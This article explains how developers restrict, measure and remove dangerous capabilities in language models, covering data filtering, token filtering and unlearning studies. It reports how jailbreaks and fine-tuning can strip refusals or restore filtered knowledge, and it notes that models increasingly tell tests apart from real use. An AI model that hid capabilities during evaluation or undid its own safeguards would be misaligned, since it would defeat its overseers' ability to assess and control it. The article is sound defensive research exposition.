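# Controlling, measuring and removing specific capabilities of AI models

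## What it means to restrict a capability

A capability of an AI model is its ability to do a particular kind of task, whether or not the model normally shows it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, pick up most of their capabilities together, because developers train them to predict an enormous body of text that covers French, tax law, organic chemistry, computer security and much else. Some of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, what a model learns about making vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop a biological weapon. Restricting a capability means making a model bad at one kind of task while leaving it as good as before at the rest.

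Developers have a practical reason to restrict a capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Refusing and being unable

Restricting a capability can mean making a model refuse to use it or removing the capability itself. A model that only refuses can still do the task, and a user may get it to comply by arguing with it or lying about what they are authorized to do. Removing the capability prevents this, because no prompt can get a model to do something it is unable to do.

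To safeguard language models, developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests or run a second program that blocks certain answers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that such methods restrict the model's output but leave the underlying capability intact. A jailbreak, which is a prompt crafted to get around the refusal, can therefore still draw that capability out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the hazardous knowledge has little to give a malicious user even after a successful jailbreak.

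A model's inability to do something is a matter of degree, and further training can teach it the capability. Much of the research on restricted models is about how much training that would take.

### Parameters, training and who holds the file

A trained language model is a file of numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes passages from a huge collection of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then slightly adjusts the parameters so that the token that came next in the text would have received a higher probability.

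The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average, over all the tokens in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1/2 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/20 gives a loss of 3.0. A model with a low loss on virology papers has, in at least one useful sense, learned some virology.

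Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse some requests. It works the same way as pretraining but usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation, so someone else with the model's weights and a modest budget can fine-tune it again to remove the refusals.

With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the model file on machines it controls and lets users send requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it and change it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a closed-weight model to a helper whose company controls your dealings with it, and an open-weight model to a helper you can take home.

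The safeguards a developer can use depend on whether it releases the model's weights. The company behind a closed model can screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and fix jailbreaks when people find them. It can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. Refusal training is still present in the copy because it is stored in the parameters, but anyone who has the parameters can train it away, and nobody can recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety. A developer who releases weights can therefore rely only on what the parameters contain or lack.

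*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, ranks training-data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model's release. It also estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If so, a capability that one company keeps on its own servers this year may well be in a downloadable model next year. The second key update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is more cautious. It cites evidence that filtering resists misuse more robustly than safeguards added by fine-tuning, but describes the techniques for open-weight models as immature overall.

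Developers of closed models also have a reason to care about inability, though a weaker one. Li and colleagues were thinking mainly of closed models when they proposed removing hazardous knowledge. Under their plan, a company would serve the restricted model to the public and keep an unrestricted version for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### Three steps and two aims

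A developer who wants a model to lack a capability can act at three points. Before and during pretraining, the developer can limit what the model learns by removing material from the training data or by controlling which parameters may learn from which data. After pretraining, someone has to measure what the model learned, because models can gain a capability from small amounts of material and from related subjects. If the measurement reveals an unwanted capability, the developer can try to remove it from the trained model, which researchers call unlearning. Measurement has recently become harder. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

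Any attempt to restrict a capability has two aims. Performance should fall on the forget domain, the material the developer wants the model to be bad at, and stay the same on the retain domain, the material the model should still handle. Either aim is trivial to meet alone. A developer could meet the first with an untrained model, which has learned no virology or anything else, and the second by leaving the model unrestricted.

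Restricting a capability is difficult when it is closely related to one that should be kept. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the domain to remove and monitored biology, which they wanted to keep, because damage would show there first. Roland and colleagues wanted models that keep any chosen combination of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language, and lack the rest. They concede that when a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate the two cleanly.

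Researchers seldom use truly dangerous material in such experiments. The most common test of hazardous knowledge, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has about 4,000 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their topics are close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous themselves, because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help the people it was meant to stop. According to Li and colleagues, a question may concern a precursor of the dangerous knowledge, a neighbouring topic, or a single component of something that is dangerous only when complete. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

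The design assumes that a model that does badly on questions about neighbouring knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues do not claim that a model with a high score has the dangerous knowledge. It may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order, and the multiple-choice format has its own weaknesses.

Medicine and Lisp are more distant proxies for dangerous capabilities, and researchers use them mostly because of cost. Rathi and Radford say they could not afford to train models large enough to show any signal on dangerous capabilities themselves. Medicine is a large, well-documented subject with a closely related neighbour, and even a fairly small model can learn some of it. Every experiment of this type leaves open whether results on medicine carry over to a subject that is narrower and less written about.

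### Scoring a missing capability in units of training

Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to measure restriction in small models. Guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%, and a weak model scores near that whether or not anyone has restricted it. Rathi and Radford found that only their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did well enough on medical exams for a meaningful comparison. Loss has no such floor, so researchers use it to compare models of all sizes.

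Raw loss is hard to interpret, though. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and then more and more slowly, so a gap of 0.2 late in training may stand for a great deal of computation, and the same gap early on for very little. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. They train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size on all the data with nothing left out, and ask how far into its training the baseline was when it was as good on the domain as the model under test. The answer is the compute ratio:

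CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

Here M is the model under test, B is the fully trained baseline, D is the domain, and ℓ(M, D) is M's loss on held-out text from D. L is the baseline's learning curve on D, which gives its loss after any number of training steps. The inverse, L⁻¹, gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached a given loss.

Roland and colleagues get the curve by measuring the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fitting a power law, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. The curve keeps falling toward zero as s increases, so a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

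In an invented example, a baseline model trains for 20,000 steps. Its virology loss is 3.15 after 2,000 steps and 2.50 at the end. A second model, trained without virology papers, finishes training with a virology loss of 3.15. The baseline reached that loss after 10% of its training, so the second model scores 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.10.

The conversion is useful because a small gap in loss can correspond to a low ratio, and how low depends on the domain. On the same invented curve (with α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0), a loss of 2.68 is only 0.18 above the baseline's final value but corresponds to a ratio of 0.50. On a domain where the baseline improves more slowly, with α = 0.05, the same gap corresponds to a ratio of 0.25.

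In practice, ratios on a forget domain are often much higher than a newcomer would expect. In one of the experiments by Roland and colleagues, on short children's stories sorted by topic, models that had never seen the forbidden topics still scored 0.78 on them. Predicting a story about aliens mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English, which the models had. In technical text, the extra loss is concentrated on a few specialised words. In a sentence about a herpes virus, for example, it was concentrated on terms like "latency" and "viral" and barely affected the grammar. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that never saw the material, since a ratio well above zero does not by itself mean that the filtering failed.

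A low ratio can also mislead if nobody checks the model's score on what it was meant to retain. In the story experiment, DEMix, an older design that gives each topic its own part of the network, had the lowest forget score, 0.26. But it scored only 0.25 on the general stories it was supposed to keep, so it had learned little overall.

Rathi and Radford report a "compute slowdown", which resembles the inverse of the compute ratio. For their largest model with the strictest filtering, the slowdown on medicine is more than 7,000, which means that an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text equally well. (Their appendix defines the slowdown as the fraction, but the headline figure is its inverse.) Inverting 7,000 gives about 0.00014, but this number may not be comparable to the compute ratio of 0.10 in the example above.

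That would be a mistake, because the two numbers are measured against different baselines. Roland and colleagues calculate the compute ratio from a single training run of a baseline the same size as the model under test, so in effect they compare that model with a large one that stopped training early. Rathi and Radford calculate the slowdown from a series of unfiltered models, each trained on the amount of text that suits its size. They plot each model's final loss against its training compute and find the point on this line where an unfiltered model would match the filtered one. In effect, they compare the filtered model with a much smaller one that finished training.

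For a given amount of compute, a small model that has finished training usually has a lower loss than a large one that has barely started. The series of baselines should therefore reach any given loss with less compute than the single run needs. This makes the filtered model look further behind, so the slowdown will tend to suggest a larger gap than the single-run figure, even when both methods are applied to the same model.

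The figure of 7,000 is best taken as "very large", because it lies at the edge of what the model series can support. The main models run from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, their training compute spans a factor of only about 900, so the matching baseline would be smaller than the smallest of them.

Both numbers compare a restricted model with an unrestricted one, so they don't measure how much the restricted model can do in absolute terms. Unrestricted models get better as they grow. Rathi and Radford found that the medical loss of their filtered models still fell with scale, but more slowly than that of the unfiltered ones. The slowdown therefore grew with model size even though the filtered models were improving at medicine.

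In Roland and colleagues' scaling experiment, the smallest baseline has 50 million parameters and trains on about 1 billion tokens, of which some 2.4 million come from virology papers. The largest has 5 billion parameters and trains on about 100 billion tokens. If a restricted model of the larger size scored 0.10 on virology, it would match a 5-billion-parameter baseline partway through training, after about 25 million virology tokens and roughly 1,000 times the compute used to train the small model. The small model, with nothing removed, scores 1.0 by definition but would almost certainly perform worse at virology. Developers can use this relative score to judge how well a restriction worked, but to decide whether a model is safe to release, they need to test what it can actually do.

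## Removing documents from the training data

Data filtering means deleting documents about a subject from the training data before pretraining begins. A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so a program has to select which ones to delete. It will miss some documents it should remove (false negatives) and remove some harmless ones (false positives).

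OpenAI had to weigh these errors in 2022, when it wanted to remove violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from text descriptions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, staff defined these categories and collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples. They used these to train classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), then improved the classifiers by having people label images that were hard to classify. They set the classifiers to miss as few violent and sexual images as possible, because they could teach a model more later but would struggle to make it forget. This removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

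To check the filter for side effects, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on all the data. The filtered copy produced fewer explicit images, as intended. But when asked for "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered copy drew a smaller majority of men. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated the suspicion about the classifiers.

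OpenAI corrected for this by reweighting the training images. It trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. If the probability was 80%, images of that kind were four times as common before filtering, so the image counted four times as much in training. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values.

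Filtering text could also change what a model learns about subjects the filter wasn't meant to affect, and a standard benchmark may not detect the change.

### A blocklist and a classifier

The most detailed public experiment on filtering text is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They wanted a language model that would do badly on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test. They started from two collections of papers compiled by WMDP's makers. One has 24,453 papers on the forget domain, including those the test questions were based on, and the other has 66,360 papers on general biology.

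The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a blocklist of technical terms. They set some of the forget-domain papers aside for testing and gave the other 15,231 to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which extracted scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. In a second round, the same model dropped terms unrelated to biological risk. The team then dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. Many of these mean little on their own ("bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine" are both on the list), and the filter flags a document only if it contains at least two terms from the list.

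The second stage is a classifier that reads the flagged documents. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. The labelled papers were all in a scientific style, so the team had a language model rewrite many of them as articles, lectures and exams, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scores each passage of a document from 0 to 1, and the filter removes the document if any passage scores above a very low threshold, 0.0105.

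Suppose one million documents from the pretraining data enter this pipeline. The blocklist passes 91.58% of them, so 915,800 go straight into the training set and 84,200 go to the classifier. The number the classifier removes depends on its threshold. At 0.5, which the team used for one additional model, it removes about 9,400 and sends the other 74,800 to the training set.

But for their two main filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues left the classifier out of this stage and removed all 84,200. The models differ only in annealing, a short final stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. The blocklist flags 93,600 out of one million annealing documents. The "strong filter" removes all of them. The "weak filter" sends them to the classifier, which removes 49,600 and keeps 44,000. The name "weak filter" is a little misleading, because that model's data was filtered with the blocklist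 alone for 500 billion of its 550 billion training tokens.

The blocklist misses little but removes a lot of harmless text. On documents with known labels, it flagged 98% of those from the forget domain, but 42% of everything it flagged came from outside it. That figure rose to 56% when the team added web pages to the test. They did not measure the error rate on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. The few removed documents they looked at included a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled in 2020, both of which the classifier had also rejected.

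Filtering takes little compute compared with training. Training one of the models took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the full two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% of that, and the weak filter took 0.61%. Generating synthetic examples to train the classifier accounted for about half of the 0.83%. Checking a document takes the same amount of compute regardless of the size of the model that will train on it, so the share should be smaller for larger models.

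### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They included an unusually large amount of scientific text in the annealing data so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for the effect of filtering to show. Filtering left less text, so they trained the filtered models on some of it twice to reach the same number of tokens.

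WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. They removed those 405 and called the remaining 868 the robust set. They also made a cloze version of the test, in which the model is not shown the options together. The test program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as its choice.

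The table gives the results in per cent. MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, PIQA and HellaSwag test everyday reasoning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 47.3 |
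| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 55.8 | 54.1 |

Both filtered models score close to chance on the cloze questions, but on the robust multiple-choice questions the strong-filter model scores 10 points above chance and the weak-filter model 9. The unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance on the same multiple-choice questions, so filtering removed only about half of the margin. Some of the remaining margin may come from test-taking skill, and some probably comes from knowledge of ordinary biology, which the filter was meant to leave intact.

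The team checked whether the filtered models did worse only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 100,000 documents of such questions, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both gained about 2 points on the robust set, so the gap between them stayed the same. This suggests that the filtered model knows less.

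Filtering did little harm to other abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA probably means little, because the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 47.1 in one of the paper's tables and 51.9 in another. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing almost a tenth of the documents did so little damage, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much.

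I would expect a real filter to have a harder time in one respect.

The team built its blocklist from the same collection of papers that the test questions came from, so the filter suited the test unusually well. A developer worried about real hazards has no collection that matches those hazards as closely, so the same method might remove less of the hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on forget-domain text. The two did about equally well as long as nobody changed the weights. Circuit breaking led to slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, and filtering led to slightly lower scores on cloze questions. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included 16 solved examples, while filtering held up better on average against prompts that a program had optimised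 to draw out correct answers. A model with both safeguards resisted the solved examples better than a model with filtering alone.

### Training the knowledge back in

The two methods gave different results once O'Brien and colleagues changed the models' weights. In adversarial fine-tuning, a tester trains the restricted model on forget-domain text to see how quickly the capability returns. The team trained their models on the WMDP forget-domain papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable test they found in earlier work ran for 3,000 steps.

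With circuit breaking, the model's score returned to the unfiltered level after a small part of this training. Circuit breaking failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no special biology text, but those articles did not raise the filtered models' scores.

Fine-tuning on forget-domain papers raised the scores. The paper plots them as curves and lists no final values, but O'Brien and colleagues write that all models improved and that the filtered ones remained "noticeably worse" than the baseline. The model card for a fine-tuned copy of the strong-filter model, *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*, reports a result less favourable to filtering. After 6,500 steps, this copy's score on the robust questions had risen from 34.6% to 43.4%, slightly above the unfiltered model's 43.0%.

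Both accounts can be true if the summary compares the filtered models with an unfiltered model that had received the same fine-tuning, since that model improved too. The accounts may also differ because the paper averages over four runs, while the card describes one. At least one filtered model had therefore caught up with the original unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions well before step 10,000. For the cloze questions, the curves are the only evidence.

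"Resistant up to 10,000 steps" therefore means that the filtered models did learn, but slowly enough to stay behind. A University of Oxford press release (2025) overstates the results when it says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

Still, this was a demanding test, because the fine-tuning text included the papers behind the questions. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They hope instead that attackers will struggle to get the data, because restoring truly dangerous knowledge requires good text about it, and collecting that text takes expertise and money. Nobody has yet measured how much this slows an attacker.

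The result also may not apply to other kinds of model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that 50 steps were enough to restore filtered knowledge of viruses in Evo2-7B, a model trained on biological sequences. A language model that has not learned a fact can also still use it if someone puts it in the prompt.

### Adding false biology

Training a model on false information might help more than only leaving out true information. A team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already shown on a small scale that training on synthetic documents can change which claims a model treats as true. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach in biology by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-domain papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice. The other replaced the content with jumbled high-school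 cell biology. They then mixed the false documents into the annealing data of models trained with the strong filter.

The false documents slightly slowed the models' relearning of the material during adversarial fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. They brought no improvement on the other tests and often raised the scores they were meant to lower.

This is odd, because false statements should not teach a model true ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better. They also note that Claude rewrote each document separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. The result may reflect the weakness of multiple-choice tests as much as the effect of false documents, and a more carefully written set of documents might work better.

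### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most of their work went into the classifier. They compared several designs:

- a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
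- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules about what counts as harmful
- a comparison of two models, one of them specialised in weapons text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better
- a very cheap classifier based on single words and word pairs
- a list of names of harmful things, which flags documents where they occur often

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions from MMLU, and a version of it without refusal training answered questions from WMDP. The team scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost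 too much, so the team scanned it with the small model.

Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. With the filter they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop on general knowledge, prose, code or the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, and the results on mathematics were noisy.

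By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the margin on the full WMDP-Bio test by 46%, and the weak filter reduced it by 42%. The comparison is rough because the models, data and questions all differ. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored not far above chance, which left little room for a filter to show an effect.

One of Anthropic's filters failed. It combined the small classifier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two steps, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one, even though Sonnet had been the best classifier on the synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues think the filter failed because real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A high classifier score is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and training a model on the filtered data and testing it is a better check.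 Chen and colleagues did not test how their filtered models respond to adversarial fine-tuning, and leave that to future work.

### What developers disclose

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these documents in August 2025 and found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. The documents included the cards for Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. None explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much it had removed, how it had chosen what to remove or how it had checked the result. The review does not cover models released since then.

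O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies say little about filtering because they don't want competitors to learn how they prepare their data, and because details about the data could expose them to copyright lawsuits. Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from filtering, but O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he has not seen much from them on the subject either.

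Anthropic's study fills part of the gap by describing the classifiers and the effect on test scores, but it omits the size of the models and the share of documents removed. It reports an experiment, not the filter used for any particular Claude model. OpenAI disclosed more about DALL·E 2 in 2022, including the share of images removed, its preference for false positives, a comparison of two models and the bias the filter caused.

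Without such details, outsiders can't tell what a developer means by "filtered". With the blocklist and classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, a developer could remove either 9,400 or 84,200 of every million pretraining documents, depending on the threshold and whether it used the classifier at all. In either case, the developer could accurately describe the data as "filtered" in its card.

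## Removing words instead of whole documents, and the effect of labelling errors

Both O'Brien et al. and the team at Anthropic filtered whole documents. Many documents cover more than one subject, so filtering this way means either losing some harmless text or keeping some forget-domain text.

Suppose a 1,000-token article about a bicycle race includes 40 tokens on how doctors treated a rider's broken collarbone. A filter that removes medical documents can delete the article and lose 960 harmless tokens, or keep it and let the model train on the 40 medical ones.

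Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the removed material that belongs to the forget domain, and recall is the share of the forget-domain material that the filter removes. Deleting the whole article gives a recall of 100% but a precision of 4%, measured in tokens, and keeping it gives a recall of 0%. A token-level filter might remove 45 tokens, 36 of them medical, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.85 for this filter.

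Mixed documents are common. Rathi and Radford ran a token-level classifier over FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and found that only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. Their document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would remove as much non-medical text as medical text, and would leave medical tokens throughout the other 82%.

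A model can learn from scattered phrases alone. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages. Some of those pages quoted a little French, and researchers could get the model to produce basic French.

### Two ways to withhold a token

Rathi and Radford tried two methods of token filtering. In both, a classifier first marks every token in the training text as forget or retain.

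The first method, loss masking, ignores the loss on forget tokens. In the sentence "the nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", the training program might not adjust the model based on its predictions of "inserted the catheter". The model still receives those words as input and uses them to predict "before lunch", so it may learn a little about catheters from the words that follow.

The second method, removal, replaces each forget token with a placeholder and ignores the loss on the placeholder too. This keeps the medical words out of the model's input, but the model has to learn from sentences with gaps.

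Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They defined medicine roughly as clinical medicine, including diagnosis, treatment, drugs, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical biochemistry. They tested the models on biology, a related domain the models were meant to retain, and on papers in fields from physics to philosophy.

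To compare token filtering with document filtering, 521-million-parameter models were trained with filters that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced the models' medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced their biology ability less.

The advantage of token removal over document filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a compute slowdown of about 30-fold on medical text, compared with more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The 7,000 figure is rough, but the gap is too large for the imprecision to change the comparison.

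### What the models could still do

The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the US licensing exam. The results text reports no noticeable damage to the subjects meant to be retained, but the chart caption mentions a slight drop in biology for the token-filtered models. A small loss in biology is plausible because the classifier has the most trouble distinguishing medical from non-medical content in that subject.

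Rathi and Radford also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat and asked them common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. According to the results text, answers from the token-filtered models were 4 times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct than those from the unfiltered model, but the chart's caption gives factors of 3 and up to 20. On non-medical requests, the filtered models' answers were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

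The wrong answers were often fluent. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model also gave the wrong causes, but its answer was still about food poisoning.

### Training the medicine back in

Rathi and Radford next fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they took an unfiltered model and applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on forget-domain text. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering held out for 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU, loss masking for 3 times as many, and removal for 13 times as many. (The paper's introduction puts the advantage over RMU at 10 times.)

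Before fine-tuning, the RMU model looked the most thoroughly restricted. Its loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the model trained with removal, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. A high loss at release is therefore a poor predictor of how long a restriction will last.

Dividing 13 by 1.5 suggests that token removal resisted fine-tuning almost 9 times as long as document filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) independently repeated the comparison with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, again with medicine as the forget domain, and found a much smaller advantage. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column is the number of fine-tuning tokens needed after token removal divided by the number needed after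 document filtering.

| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token removal | Biology, document filter | Biology, token removal | Fine-tuning tokens, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 | 1.26 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 | 1.51 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 | 1.50 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 | 2.16 |

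Token removal damaged medicine more than document removal did at every size, but it also damaged biology more. With both filters, the medical loss rose about three to four times as much as the biology loss. This supports token filtering less strongly than Rathi and Radford's own comparison, in which token filtering did less damage to biology for the same damage to medicine. But Glarou and Jaggi tested only one setting of each filter at each size, so their result does not refute the earlier one. A milder token filter might have matched the document filter on medicine with less damage to biology.

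Model size may explain part of the difference in fine-tuning, since the ratio was highest for the largest model and Rathi and Radford's largest model was even bigger. All of these amounts are small. At 1.03 billion parameters, recovery took about 100,000 tokens of medical text after document filtering and 230,000 after token removal, or around 0.001% of the text used in pretraining. Token removal is more durable than document filtering, but after either one, models of this size needed little fine-tuning to bring down their loss on medical text.

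### Labelling the tokens

Token filtering needs a label for every token in the corpus, and good labels are harder to get for tokens than for documents. A person or a chatbot can easily say whether an article is about medicine, but it is less clear which of its words should count as medical.

Rathi and Radford got their first labels from the activations of another language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Activations are the long list of numbers a model produces as it reads a token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks these activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject. One might respond to health information in general, and another to research data on a particular drug.

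The labelling had four steps:

1. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and a second one judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had about 600 medical features.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, at 4 standard deviations or more above their average.
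3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not only the word "catheter".
4. They used the labelled sample to train a much smaller classifier, because running Gemma and its autoencoder over the entire corpus would have cost too much.

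The small classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" might belong to medicine or to computer security, and the word that settles which may come later in the sentence. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models together, one reading left to right and the other right to left. They then used a linear classifier on the two models' combined activations to label each token as medical or not.

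They trained this classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. The final 224-million-parameter version had an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. More than half of the gain came from pairing two models that read in opposite directions, and making those models larger added a little more. Training them on extra medical papers barely changed the score on web text.

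The document-level classifier made a worse filter despite its higher F1 score of 0.941. Its score is calculated over documents, so flagging a medical article counts as fully correct even if half of the article's words are harmless. F1 scores are therefore only comparable between classifiers that label the same unit. Among their token-level classifiers, Rathi and Radford found that better scores led to better filters when each classifier removed 20% of the tokens.

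For some subjects, a sparse autoencoder may have no suitable features. Rathi and Radford tested a cheaper source of labels. Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token was given the label of the text around it. Token-level classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse. In another test, they trained larger classifiers on labels from small, weak ones. The larger token-level classifier did better than the one that labelled its data, but the larger document-level classifier did worse.

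### How errors weaken a filter

Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors matter by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping 10% of its labels at random would raise this to about 19% rather than 21%, because a few of the flips would correct existing mistakes.

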